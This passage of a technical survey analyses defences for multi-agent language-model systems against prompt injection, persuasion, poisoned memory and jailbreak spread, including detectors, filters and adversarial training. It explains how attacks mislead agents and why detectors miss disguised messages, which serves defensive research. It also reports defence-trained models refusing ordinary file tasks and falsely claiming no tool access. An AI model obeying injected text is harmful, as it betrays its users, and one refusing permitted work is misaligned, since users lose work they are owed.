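$N(i)$ is the set of agents that send messages to $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is the embedding of the link. The function $\psi$ combines a neighbour's list with $e_{ij}$, AGGR merges the results from all neighbours, and COMB merges the outcome with the agent's own list. In the earlier five-agent tree, agent 5 talks only to agent 2. One layer adds information about agent 2 to agent 5's list, and a second layer adds information about agents 1 and 4. An agent's score therefore depends on its own words, its neighbours' messages and its position.

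After the last layer, $L$, a trained function $f$ reduces each list to one number, and $\sigma$ converts that number into a probability that the agent is an attacker:

$$p_i = \sigma\left(f\left(h_i^{(L)}\right)\right)$$

G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of agents assigned high probabilities, so they can still receive messages but can't send them. In the tree, cutting agent 2's outgoing links would also stop agents 4 and 5 from receiving messages from other agents.

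The developer needs conversations with known attackers to train the network. For each agent $i$, the network estimates the probability $p_i$ that the agent is an attacker. The training penalty is $-\log p_i$ for an attacker and $-\log(1-p_i)$ for any other agent, so an attacker given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the penalty, while one given 0.1 adds 2.30. Wang and colleagues produced their training conversations by planting attackers in groups of GPT-4o-mini agents.

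They then tested the detector on groups running five different models. Their attack success rate is again a share of agents, and it includes ordinary mistakes. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering commonsense questions, 29% were wrong before any discussion. After three rounds, 46% were wrong without a defence and 27.5% with G-Safeguard, so the detector prevented essentially all of the spread. In a random network of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the share rose from 24% to 76% without a defence and to 32% with G-Safeguard.

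Results for hostile instructions in tool outputs were less consistent. With GPT-4o-mini in a tree topology, G-Safeguard lowered the attack success rate from 47.5% to 4.2%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate rose in all four topologies, for example from 16.7% to 25% in a star. Wang and colleagues conclude that the detector generalises easily to other models, but their results for tool attacks support this only for some models.

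The detector was trained on groups of eight agents but worked well in larger ones. It lowered the attack success rate from 50.8% to 11.5% among 65 agents and from 22.8% to 2.2% among 80. However, it acts only after agents have spoken, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack has already misled some of them by then. If agent 4 has emailed the user's files during the round, cutting its links can't undo that.

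### Training on harmless conversations

Labelled attacks are hard to collect for a system that nobody has attacked yet. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, avoid the need for them by training only on normal conversations. Other detectors change what happens to a suspect:

| Detector | Training data | When it acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Labelled attackers | After agents reply | Cuts the suspect's outgoing links |
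| BlindGuard | Harmless conversations | After agents reply | Cuts the suspect's links |
| INFA-Guard | Labelled attackers and infected agents | After agents reply | Replaces attackers and rewrites infected agents' replies |
| SAIGuard | Harmless conversations | Before delivery | Blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it |

BlindGuard creates its own examples of abnormal agents by adding noise to the embeddings of normal ones. If $x$ is an agent's embedding and $\epsilon$ is a random list of the same length, the altered embedding is

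$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha \|x\| \frac{\epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|}$$

With the chosen $\alpha = 0.8$, this moves the embedding in a random direction by 80% of its length. A small network then learns to place normal agents close together and altered ones far away. Its input for each agent combines the agent's embedding with averages over its neighbours and over the whole group.

In use, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all $N$ agents:

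$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos(z_i, z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's output for agent $i$, and the cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. Suppose two agents have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same side of a discussion and 0.5 if they are on opposite sides. With three honest agents and two attackers, the average is 0.8 for each honest agent and 0.7 for each attacker, so the attackers look abnormal. If one honest agent switches sides, the averages reverse and the two remaining honest agents look abnormal. BlindGuard therefore has to act before the attackers' side becomes the majority.

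Miao and colleagues planted three attackers in each group and had BlindGuard flag the three agents with the highest scores. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent, where 50% is no better than guessing. When the attackers argued for wrong answers to commonsense questions, G-Safeguard's AUC was at least 99% and BlindGuard's was 75% to 86%. In a star network, the attack success rate fell from 50.3% to 19.3% with G-Safeguard and 22.0% with BlindGuard. The difference between the detectors was larger in a random network, where the rate fell from 42% to 19% with G-Safeguard and 30% with BlindGuard.

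Labelled data helped less when the type of attack changed. When Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on persuasion and tested it on false material planted in agents' memories, its AUC was 60% to 64%, compared with 94% to 96% in their main test. BlindGuard's AUC was 73% to 79% on the same test. With the agents connected in a chain, the attack success rate was 19% with G-Safeguard and 9% with BlindGuard.

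BlindGuard's training may contribute less than its design suggests. Miao and colleagues tested the scoring rule directly on the ready-made embeddings, without their trained network. Removing the trained network lowered AUC by only 1 to 5 points on the memory attacks. On persuasion in a random network, the untrained version had the higher AUC, at 77.8% compared with 75.1%. Much of the detection therefore seems to come from identifying which agents differ from the rest, which a defender could do without training.

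BlindGuard can mistake honest agents for attackers when they differ from the rest. In one case, it flagged honest agents as suspicious when they used an unusual format or made extra assumptions in solving a probability problem. In groups without attackers, accuracy on commonsense questions stayed within two points of its normal level. If BlindGuard still flagged three agents in these runs, all three were false alarms, but they did little harm because each agent could answer the question alone. The same mistake would do more damage in a team that relies on one agent for database access.

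Another version flags every agent whose score is above a threshold, so it can be used without knowing the number of attackers. It did about as well as flagging a fixed number of agents in some networks but worse in others. For memory attacks in a random network, the attack success rate was 15% with the threshold and 8.7% with the fixed number.

### Attackers and the agents they infect

Silencing the attacker doesn't stop an agent that has already accepted a wrong answer from repeating it. *INFA-Guard* calls such an agent infected, meaning that it started with a right answer and isn't under the attacker's control, but other agents have misled it. In a preliminary experiment, the attack success rate was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defense dealt only with the original attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents.

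INFA-Guard's graph network receives each agent's latest embedding, that embedding's change since the previous round and its average over all rounds. The change matters because an infected agent changes its position, while an attacker may argue for the same answer throughout. The network then estimates the probability that each agent is an original attacker, $P_{\mathrm{atk}}$, and the probability that it is infected, $P_{\mathrm{inf}}$.

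An infection has to come from a neighbour, so training penalises the network for finding an infected agent with no suspicious neighbours. For agent $i$ with neighbours $j$, the penalty is

$$P_{i,\mathrm{inf}}\left(1-\max_j P_{j,\mathrm{atk}}\right)^2\left(1-\max_j P_{j,\mathrm{inf}}\right)^2$$

Suppose $P_{i,\mathrm{inf}}$ is 0.8, and the highest probabilities among the neighbours are 0.1 for attack and 0.2 for infection. The penalty is then $0.8 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.41$. If one neighbour has an attack probability of 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to 0.005.

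INFA-Guard replaces a suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least likely to be one, and uses a language model to rewrite the replies of infected agents. This keeps all the links between agents in place, but the copy includes the other agent's role, memory and tools. If INFA-Guard wrongly suspects the only programmer in a team of specialists, the team could end up with two testers and no programmer.

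The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds in random networks:

| Attack | Agents' model | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, commonsense | GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Persuasion, commonsense | Qwen3 235B | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Hostile tool outputs | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Hostile tool outputs | Qwen3 235B | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
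| Poisoned memory | GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Poisoned memory | Qwen3 235B | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Without retraining, INFA-Guard also lowered the rate from 20.9% to 9.1% in groups of 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% in groups of 50.

Some of this improvement may come from the model that rewrites infected agents' replies rather than from better detection. That model is GPT-4o, and its prompt tells it to give the correct answer, so when the agents run on GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model answers some of the questions for them. Removing the replacement and rewriting step weakened the defence more than removing any other part. INFA-Guard also needs more detailed labels than G-Safeguard, because its training data must identify infected agents in each round.

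### Checking messages before delivery

SAIGuard is a trained detector that checks a message before the recipient can act on it. *SAIGuard* describes this check as simulating the message's effects, but the check uses a graph network and a decoder trained in 20 passes through harmless conversations.

SAIGuard adds the embedding of an incoming message to the recipient's state and passes the result through two layers of the graph network. Each layer represents one round of communication, so the output is a rough forecast of how the message will affect the group. The decoder then reconstructs the forecast. Because it was trained only on harmless conversations, it should make larger errors on forecasts for hostile messages.

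The alarm threshold depends on the errors $S$ that the decoder makes on harmless conversations:

$$\tau = \mathrm{median}(S) + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}(S)$$

MAD is the median distance of the errors from their median. For example, if five harmless messages produce errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9, the median is 1.2 and the MAD is 0.1. The threshold is then 1.64, so the message with an error of 1.9 would trigger a false alarm. SAIGuard checks the forecast for each agent and for the group, and raises an alarm if any error exceeds its threshold.

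The main test used groups of eight GPT-4o-mini agents with three attacks in each. Averaged over four topologies and four types of attack, the attack success rate was 34.6% without a defence, 20.3% with BlindGuard, 17.4% with G-Safeguard and 5.4% with SAIGuard. Task success, which here required at least half the agents to be right, rose from 63.8% without a defence to 89.8% with SAIGuard. SAIGuard's largest advantage was against poisoned memory, where attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time, compared with about 40% for each of the two older detectors.

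However, SAIGuard has information that the older detectors lack. When an attacker gives an agent a hostile prompt, SAIGuard can examine that prompt and replace it with a harmless one, so the agent never becomes adversarial. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard examine only what the agent writes afterwards. SAIGuard would lose this advantage with an agent that another firm runs.

The attacks in this test were also fairly easy to recognise. SAIGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hostile messages caught, was 98.7%. It was still 96.0% without the forecast, using a simpler comparison with harmless conversations.

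### Messages a detector must accept

Zhang and colleagues proved that detectors based on embeddings must also accept messages sufficiently close to harmless ones. Let $s(h)$ be the score of a message with embedding $h$, and suppose the detector accepts the message if $s(h) \geq 0$. The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between embeddings:

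$$|s(h) - s(h')| \leq L\,\|h - h'\|$$

Second, every harmless message scores at least $\gamma$, a positive number called the margin. The detector must then accept every message within a distance of $\gamma/L$ of a harmless one. The proof takes one line. If $h_b$ is a harmless message and $h$ is no further than $\gamma/L$ from it, then

$$s(h) \geq s(h_b) - L\,\|h - h_b\| \geq \gamma - L \cdot \frac{\gamma}{L} = 0$$

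For example, if $\gamma = 0.6$ and $L = 2$, the detector accepts everything within 0.3 of a harmless message. A message at a distance of 0.25 scores at least $0.6 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.1$, whatever it contains. At a distance of 0.5, the theorem guarantees only a score of at least −0.4, so the detector may accept or reject the message.

Hostile messages that closely resemble normal ones can therefore escape such a detector. Reducing the margin shrinks the region the detector must accept, but it also brings harmless messages closer to rejection. Making the score change more steeply shrinks the region too, but small differences in harmless wording then affect the score more. The theorem doesn't show that a message inside the region can do damage. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the stealthier attacks they tested did mislead agents, so they turned to pruning messages by the model's confidence.

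High scores against obvious attacks are weak evidence that this region is small. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers in earlier tests often wrote highly persuasive messages, while honest agents exchanged short statements about the task. A detector can separate these two kinds of message almost perfectly without drawing a tight boundary around the harmless ones. G-Safeguard's near-perfect AUC may partly reflect how much the attackers' messages differed from those of honest agents.

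The theorem doesn't apply directly to BlindGuard's standard version, which flags the three agents with the highest anomaly scores, however low those scores are. It can still miss an attacker if three honest agents score higher. Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against one simple adaptive attack, and its AUC stayed between 76% and 84%, but they acknowledge that carefully disguised attacks may get through.

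### Removing instructions from untrusted text

DataFilter is a small language model that processes the text itself instead of scoring its embedding. It receives the user's request and untrusted data, and returns the data without any injected instructions. Suppose an employer asks an agent to assess a CV that includes a line telling the agent to recommend the candidate. DataFilter should delete that line and pass on the rest.

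DataFilter uses the user's request to judge whether a command belongs in the data. Deleting every command would be simpler but would destroy useful text. In one benchmark, for example, the agent needs to read a to-do list in an email, and the list consists largely of commands. DataFilter's developers fine-tuned it on harmless texts and texts with simulated injections, each paired with the version the filter should return.

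Across three benchmarks, DataFilter lowered the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2%, counting only the most successful of several attack methods on each benchmark. It reduced the agents' usefulness by about 1%. PromptArmor, its training-free counterpart, let 5.9% of attacks succeed and reduced usefulness by 4.1%. DataFilter's developers did not test attacks that use automated optimisation and acknowledge that the most advanced of these can break all existing defences.

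In a multi-agent system, DataFilter fits best between a tool and the agent that reads its output. In the earlier job applicant example, it might have deleted the planted instruction before the notification agent treated it as a request. Filtering messages between agents is harder, because an orchestrator's legitimate requests are also instructions. The filter would also do little for the five voting agents, since an argument for D needn't contain an instruction.

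### Infections that spread through images

Agents that process images as well as text can spread a jailbreak, an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules. One agent retrieves a hostile sample from its memory, behaves badly as a result and infects the agents it talks to. Earlier defences introduced a "cure" sample, optimised to spread more easily than the hostile one so that agents would retrieve it instead. The defender releases this trained sample into the system without changing any agent's weights or adding a detector.

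*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that a cure makes the agents' responses uniform and suppresses the infection without really removing it. It proposes Foresight-Guided Local Purification, a training-free alternative in which each agent simulates its own behaviour over the next few rounds under several personas (assumed characters). The defence uses the diversity of what the agent retrieves and says across these personas to decide whether the agent is infected. If so, it removes the infection from that agent without releasing anything into the rest of the system.

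Low diversity presumably indicates an attack because a hostile sample that dominates an agent's memory makes the agent behave similarly under every persona. But an honest agent may also repeat its answer when a question has only one right answer, so the test seems better suited to open-ended conversation than to a vote between A and D. The test avoids the work of optimising a cure but adds computation to each conversation. If each simulated reply takes one model call, three personas and three future rounds require nine calls per agent for every check.

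## Training the agents to resist attack

Training-based defences change the agent itself, whereas detectors and software limits protect an agent that would still be vulnerable to any hostile text that got through. Some training methods teach a single model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, and others train several agents together against attackers that also improve.

### Teaching a model which text to obey

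A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and prompt injection exploits the model's difficulty in telling them apart. StruQ puts a reserved marker at the start of each part. A filter also removes these markers from untrusted data before the model reads it, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper on breaking such defences. Without the filter, an attacker could add a marker to make the rest of the data look like a new instruction.

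The markers help only if the model has learned what they mean, so StruQ's developers also fine-tuned the model on examples of injection. Suppose the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data describe its purpose, which is to check whether a number is prime. An injected line then asks whether dinosaurs exist. The training example pairs this whole input, $x$, with the wanted reply, $y_w$, which is the function. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, write the loss that this training minimises as

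$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

They argue that this loss is incomplete because it doesn't include the probability of the unwanted reply. If training raises the probability of the function from 10% to 40%, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92, even if the model still answers the dinosaur question 30% of the time. In a two-class classifier, raising the probability of one class lowers that of the other, but in a language model the added probability can come from many other replies.

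SecAlign therefore trains on both replies. It uses preference optimisation, a method that developers also use to make models follow human preferences, and treats the answer to the injected instruction, $y_l$, as the reply to avoid:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ those of the model before training, so $g(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the reply $y$. In the loss, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly changes in likelihood affect the result. At the start, the two models are the same, so the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training makes the function ten times as likely and the dinosaur answer a million times less likely,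 the loss falls to 0.18. A program can build these pairs from ordinary training data, so nobody has to label them by hand.

Chen and colleagues used SecAlign to train five models on two simple kinds of injection, then tested them on harder ones, including attacks that use the model's own weights to search for effective text. Handwritten attacks never succeeded, and search-based attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. Against StruQ, one search-based attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. The SecAlign models did ordinary tasks about as well as they had before the training. The researchers later used an improved version of SecAlign to build Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model with openly available weights.

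In a multi-agent system, this protection depends on where the software puts each message. In the earlier job applicant example, the planted instruction reached the notification agent inside the orchestrator's request. A notification agent with SecAlign training would receive it in the trusted field and might well obey it. To prevent this, the developer would have to put the summary in the data field, the same separation that multi-CaMeL makes between messages and variables. Like DataFilter, the training does little against persuasion in a vote.

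### Attackers and defenders that train together

Pan and colleagues object to training on a fixed set of attacks because agents may learn to resist only those attacks. They also argue that training agents one at a time leaves out how agents cooperate on defence. Their method, AdvEvo-MARL, trains attackers and defenders in the same conversations. Both learn by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give replies that earn high rewards and less likely to give replies that earn low ones.

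The attackers need some skill before the defenders can learn from them, so training begins with a warm-up stage. Pan and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets and rewrote them using known ways of evading safety training. A reasoning model added explanations of how each rewriting worked, and a second model filtered out poor ones. The attackers then learned to imitate the resulting 4,000 or so examples.

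In the second stage, the attackers rewrite hostile prompts while the defenders, who are the system's working agents, solve mathematics problems and try to resist. Pan and colleagues describe the contest as a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\pi_{\mathcal{D}}}\ \min_{\pi_{\mathcal{A}}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[G_{\mathcal{D}} - G_{\mathcal{A}}\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of defenders and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attackers. For each set, $\pi$ stands for its members' policies and $G$ for the sum of their rewards. The defenders try to make the difference between the two sums large, and the attackers try to make it small. The rewards are

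$$R_k = \begin{cases} \gamma_f f - \alpha_s s & \text{for an attacker} \\ \alpha_s s + \beta_t t + \gamma_f f & \text{for a defender} \end{cases}$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for a safe output and −1 for an unsafe one. The task score $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The format score $f$ is 0.5 if the agent sets out its reasoning in the required way and −0.1 if it doesn't. In the first half of training, safety has the larger weight ($\alpha_s = 1$, $\beta_t = 0.5$). In the second half, the two weights swap.

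Pan and colleagues give no value for $\gamma_f$, so let it be 1. A defender that stays safe, gets the mathematics wrong and uses the right format then earns, in the first half,

$$R = 1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.0$$

The same calculation gives the other cases:

| Defender's reply, in the right format | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Safe but wrong | 1.0 | 0.0 |
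| Unsafe but correct | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe and wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 |

By the end of training, a defender therefore receives more reward for solving the problem unsafely than for failing at it safely. Solving it safely always brings the highest reward, but on problems that are too hard for the agent, the swap could weaken what it learned in the first half.

Attackers get no extra reward when a defender gets the mathematics wrong, so they learn to cause harmful output rather than to argue for a false answer. The method therefore does not directly train agents to resist the kind of persuasion that can change a vote from A to D.

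Defenders' rewards depend on both the system's final output and their own replies. If only the final output counted, an agent that wrote something harmful would still get full credit whenever the others corrected it.

The training then compares each agent with its own side. The baseline is the average reward of all defenders in that conversation, and an agent's advantage is its reward minus this baseline:

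$$\hat{A}_k = r_k - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} r_j$$

Suppose three defenders earn 2, 2 and 0. The average is 1.33, so their advantages are 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33, and training makes the third agent's reply less likely. To keep each update small, the method limits how much credit it gives for a change in probability. If $\rho$ is the new probability of a piece of the reply divided by the old one, the update maximises

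$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an advantage of 0.67, the value rises until $\rho$ reaches 1.2 and then stays at 0.80. A further penalty keeps the agent close to the model it started from.

However, because the defenders share a baseline, they learn nothing from the worst outcome under this formula. If an attack fools all three equally, they get the same reward and each has an advantage of zero. The attackers have their own baseline, and a lone attacker would always have an advantage of zero, so at least two have to train together.

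### Results against evolving attackers

The table compares trained agents with the undefended groups of three described earlier, which received hostile prompts in their messages while solving competition mathematics.

| Topology | Attack success, untrained | Attack success, trained | Contagion, untrained | Contagion, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 13.3% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 1.1% |
| Tree | 31.7% | 1.7% | 22.5% | 3.9% |
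| Complete | 33.3% | 3.3% | 67.8% | 45.2% |

In the complete network, the final output was nearly always safe, but 45% of agents behaved unsafely at some point. Pan and colleagues write that their models are meant to keep contagion below 35% in every setting, but they report rates of up to 50.4%.

AdvEvo-MARL usually did better than Challenger and Inspector on the same models. However, groups of GPT-4o-mini agents with no added defence were at least as safe as the trained 7-billion-parameter agents in every complete-network test, and the GPT-4o-mini groups' contagion rate never exceeded 2.5%. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to put trusted instructions ahead of less trusted ones. A commercial model may therefore already have some of the protection that AdvEvo-MARL adds to a small open model.

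Pan and colleagues also tried simpler forms of training, one in which the attackers drew their prompts from a fixed pool and another in which each defender trained alone. When one agent in the test had a malicious character, full AdvEvo-MARL lowered attack success by 12% (apparently percentage points) compared with either version. The rates in that test come in steps of 0.99%, which implies about 100 questions, so the difference is about 12 runs. Evolving attackers helped only marginally against hostile messages and hijacked user requests.

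Late in training, the attackers' prompts became more varied and the defenders became more robust. Pan and colleagues suggest that the variety caused the robustness, but both could have increased simply because training continued. The comparison with a fixed pool is better evidence for their suggestion. Removing the shared baseline made training unstable, and the defenders' replies became about 13% shorter over the last 50 steps. Pan and colleagues attribute this to defenders putting caution ahead of completing the task.

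Training had little effect on performance when there were no attacks. On mathematics, science and programming tests, groups of 3-billion-parameter agents lost at most 3% in accuracy, and the larger agents improved on all three. The largest gain was 3.67%, which is small for tests of this size. On the 60-question mathematics test, one answer is worth 1.7 points. Training also included practice on 4,000 mathematics problems, which the untrained agents did not get and which could explain part of the gain. Agents trained against fixed attackers scored up to 4% lower than those trained against evolving ones.

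### Methods that train a group and methods that train one agent

*Evo-MARL*, an earlier method from the same group, also trains agents that work together. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolving attacker too, but trains a single agent that uses tools.

| Method | What it trains | Source of the training attacks |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ and SecAlign | One model | A program that inserts instructions into data |
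| Evo-MARL | Three agents that share one set of weights | A pool of prompts that a search program varies |
| AdvEvo-MARL | Several agents with separate weights | Attackers that train alongside them |
| AgentSafeEvo | One tool-using agent | One attacker that trains alongside it |

Evo-MARL's three agents form a chain in which one analyses the problem, one solves it and one checks the answer. The experimenters add hostile text to the replies of a randomly chosen agent and every agent after it. A program alters and recombines attack prompts, keeps those that succeed most often and uses them to produce the next set, rather than training the attackers by reinforcement. All defenders share one reward based on the final output, so an agent that behaved badly can still be rewarded when another agent corrects it.

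In one test, a model that could process images first complied with a harmful request, and three other agents then decided in turn whether to agree with it. With 1.5-billion-parameter agents, Evo-MARL lowered attack success from 69% to 48% and raised accuracy on 100 mathematics problems from 43% to 48%. Untrained 7-billion-parameter agents did better on both measures, with 36% attack success and 65% accuracy. On the other two safety tests, however, the trained small agents were safer than the untrained large ones.

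AgentSafeEvo gives its attacker more freedom by letting it write a whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return. The attacker can plant an instruction in a result, misdescribe a tool or supply false information. The defender attempts each task several times, and a separate model judges every attempt. An attempt earns 1 for staying safe and 1 for meeting the legitimate part of the request, and loses 1 for each failure. The reward discourages an agent from refusing everything, because a refusal counts as success only if the whole request is harmful.

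The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward. Suppose the defender's four attempts earn 2, 2, 0 and 0. The attacker earns −1, and the defender learns to favour the first two attempts. If all four attempts earn −2, the attacker gets its best possible reward of 2, but the defender has no better attempt to learn from. AdvEvo-MARL's baseline has a similar problem, but it compares replies by several agents instead of attempts by one.

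Wang and colleagues address it by giving more weight to tasks on which the defender's results vary. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task $i$, and $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average over tasks generated from the same starting point, the weight is

$$w_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma}}{\max_j |\sigma_j - \bar{\sigma}|}$$

If three tasks have standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0, and $\lambda = 0.5$, their weights are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The attacker gets half the usual credit for the third task, which the defender always fails.

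Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way and compared it with a version trained against an attacker that stopped learning after its warm-up. The version whose attacker kept learning also used the task weights.

| Test | Untrained | Fixed attacker | Evolving attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, attack success | 49.1% | 31.0% | 17.8% |
| AgentHarm, harm score | 50.4 | 30.0 | 6.5 |
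| AgentDojo, attack success | 22.2% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 53.6% | 61.4% | 66.5% |
| ToolHop, accuracy without attacks | 21.8% | 39.4% | 48.0% |

Agent-SafetyBench covers many kinds of unsafe action, AgentHarm uses harmful requests, and AgentDojo uses injected instructions. Training against the fixed attacker produced nearly all of the reduction in attack success on AgentDojo. Letting the attacker evolve made more difference on the broader tests. The gains on ToolHop, which requires several tools in sequence, may come partly from practice with tools, as with the mathematics problems in AdvEvo-MARL.

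Wang and colleagues also tested the trained defender against the attacker that had learned to beat it. The attacks succeeded 49.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% against the untrained model. The attacker had also become more effective against other models. Its success rate against GPT-5, which had no part in the training, rose from 12.3% to 22.5%. A developer who uses such a method therefore also produces an attack tool that must be kept secure. Wang and colleagues leave messages and delegation between agents to future work, so AgentSafeEvo offers no direct evidence about groups of agents.

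### The Autonomy Tax

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) claim that training against prompt injection systematically destroys an agent's ability to do its job. They gave 97 AgentDojo tasks to small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and allowed up to ten steps per task. The tasks contained no real attacks, but each tool result had a 30% chance of including an attack-like phrase.

| Base model | Training | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
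|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

In one example, a user asked an agent to find a quarterly report in a folder. Llama 3 without the defensive training listed the files and found it. The SecAlign version replied that it couldn't access files, although its prompt listed the tools for doing so, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. Li and Zhao attribute such failures to the models learning a shortcut, which is to react to wording typical of attacks, such as "ignore", instead of to what the text means.

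They also argue that an early failure leads to repeated failed retries. The Mistral results fit this, but the StruQ results on Llama 3 don't. Only 22.7% of those runs began with a valid action, yet the agents completed 80.4% of tasks. Even if every run with a valid start succeeded, about three quarters of the others must have recovered. The first action also predicts the outcome poorly across models. With SecAlign, Llama 3 and Mistral began with a valid action about equally often but completed 63.9% and 1.0% of tasks, respectively.

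The abstract compares timeouts on 99% of tasks with 13% for baselines, but these figures come from different base models. The 99% is for Mistral trained with SecAlign, while the 13% is for Llama 3 without defense training. SecAlign raised timeouts from 49.5% to 99% of tasks for Mistral and from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama 3. Both are serious losses, though smaller than the abstract's comparison suggests.

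The completion rates may be too high. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing with the correct result, but completions and timeouts add up to 100% in every row. This would mean that no model ever finished a task incorrectly, which is hard to believe of models this small. The measure probably counts any run that finished in time, whether or not the result was correct.

A more basic difficulty is how Li and Zhao trained their version of SecAlign. In the original SecAlign, the preferred reply carries out the real instruction and ignores the injected one. In Li and Zhao's sample training pair, the user asks for a file's contents, and the preferred reply refuses because the file contains an attack. A model trained on such pairs learns to refuse, so it's not surprising that nearly half of their model's first actions were refusals. Meta SecAlign, which its own developers trained, had no refusals.

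Meta SecAlign's task completion rate was only one percentage point below the baseline's, a difference of about one task in 97. The baseline is Llama 3, but Meta SecAlign is built on Llama 3.1, so the exact loss from SecAlign training is unknown. When Li and Zhao marked all tool results as untrusted, as Meta SecAlign's developers intended, it completed 89.7% of tasks. Li and Zhao object that it gave no warnings about the attack-like phrases, but SecAlign trains a model to ignore such phrases and finish the task.

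Li and Zhao also report that training made the models less secure. They tested the models on 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts. Untrained Llama 3 refused 82.7% of the attacks, compared with 37.4% for StruQ and 26.7% for SecAlign. However, they had chosen 160 of the attacks (55%) because untrained models refused them and trained ones complied. That selection alone could account for most of the 45-to-56-point drop. They chose the other 129 attacks because these often got past several defences. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the set is meant to reveal kinds of failure, not to estimate how often they occur.

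Many of these samples also contain harmful requests from the user rather than prompt injections. For example, a user says they are writing a novel and asks for realistic dialogue about hacking. SecAlign trains a model to follow the user and ignore instructions in data, so it doesn't train the model to refuse such requests.

Li and Zhao's last objection is that a developer must find hostile text before marking it as untrusted, and finding it is the problem the defence was supposed to solve. But the developer can mark text by its origin, as CaMeL does, without judging the content. The objection is stronger when a user pastes a hostile document into a request, because the software may then treat the whole request as trusted.

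The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that training which rewards refusal can ruin a small model's ability to act as an agent. Li and Zhao propose training on complete tasks and rewarding valid actions. AgentSafeEvo, which rewards completed work, improved its model's tool use.

### Trained resistance in commercial models

The developers of the most capable models also train them to resist injected instructions, and publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. These results describe finished models, so they don't separate the effect of this training from that of greater general ability. But they are better evidence of how resistant a model itself can become than results from small research models.

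Results with and without extra protection are available for Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card Anthropic published in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that an attack on it in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, with no added safeguards. The model was much weaker when it operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on:

| Attempts by the attacker | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
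|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | Not given |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure of 78.6% suggests that in some scenarios the model resists the attack however many times the attacker tries, while in others it eventually fails. The safeguards stopped some of the attacks that got past the model, but persistent attackers still succeeded more than half the time.

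Later models did much better. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded against browser agents running on Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios, though the article doesn't specify whether added safeguards were on. The 95% confidence interval for the true attack success rate in that test extends to 2.8%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

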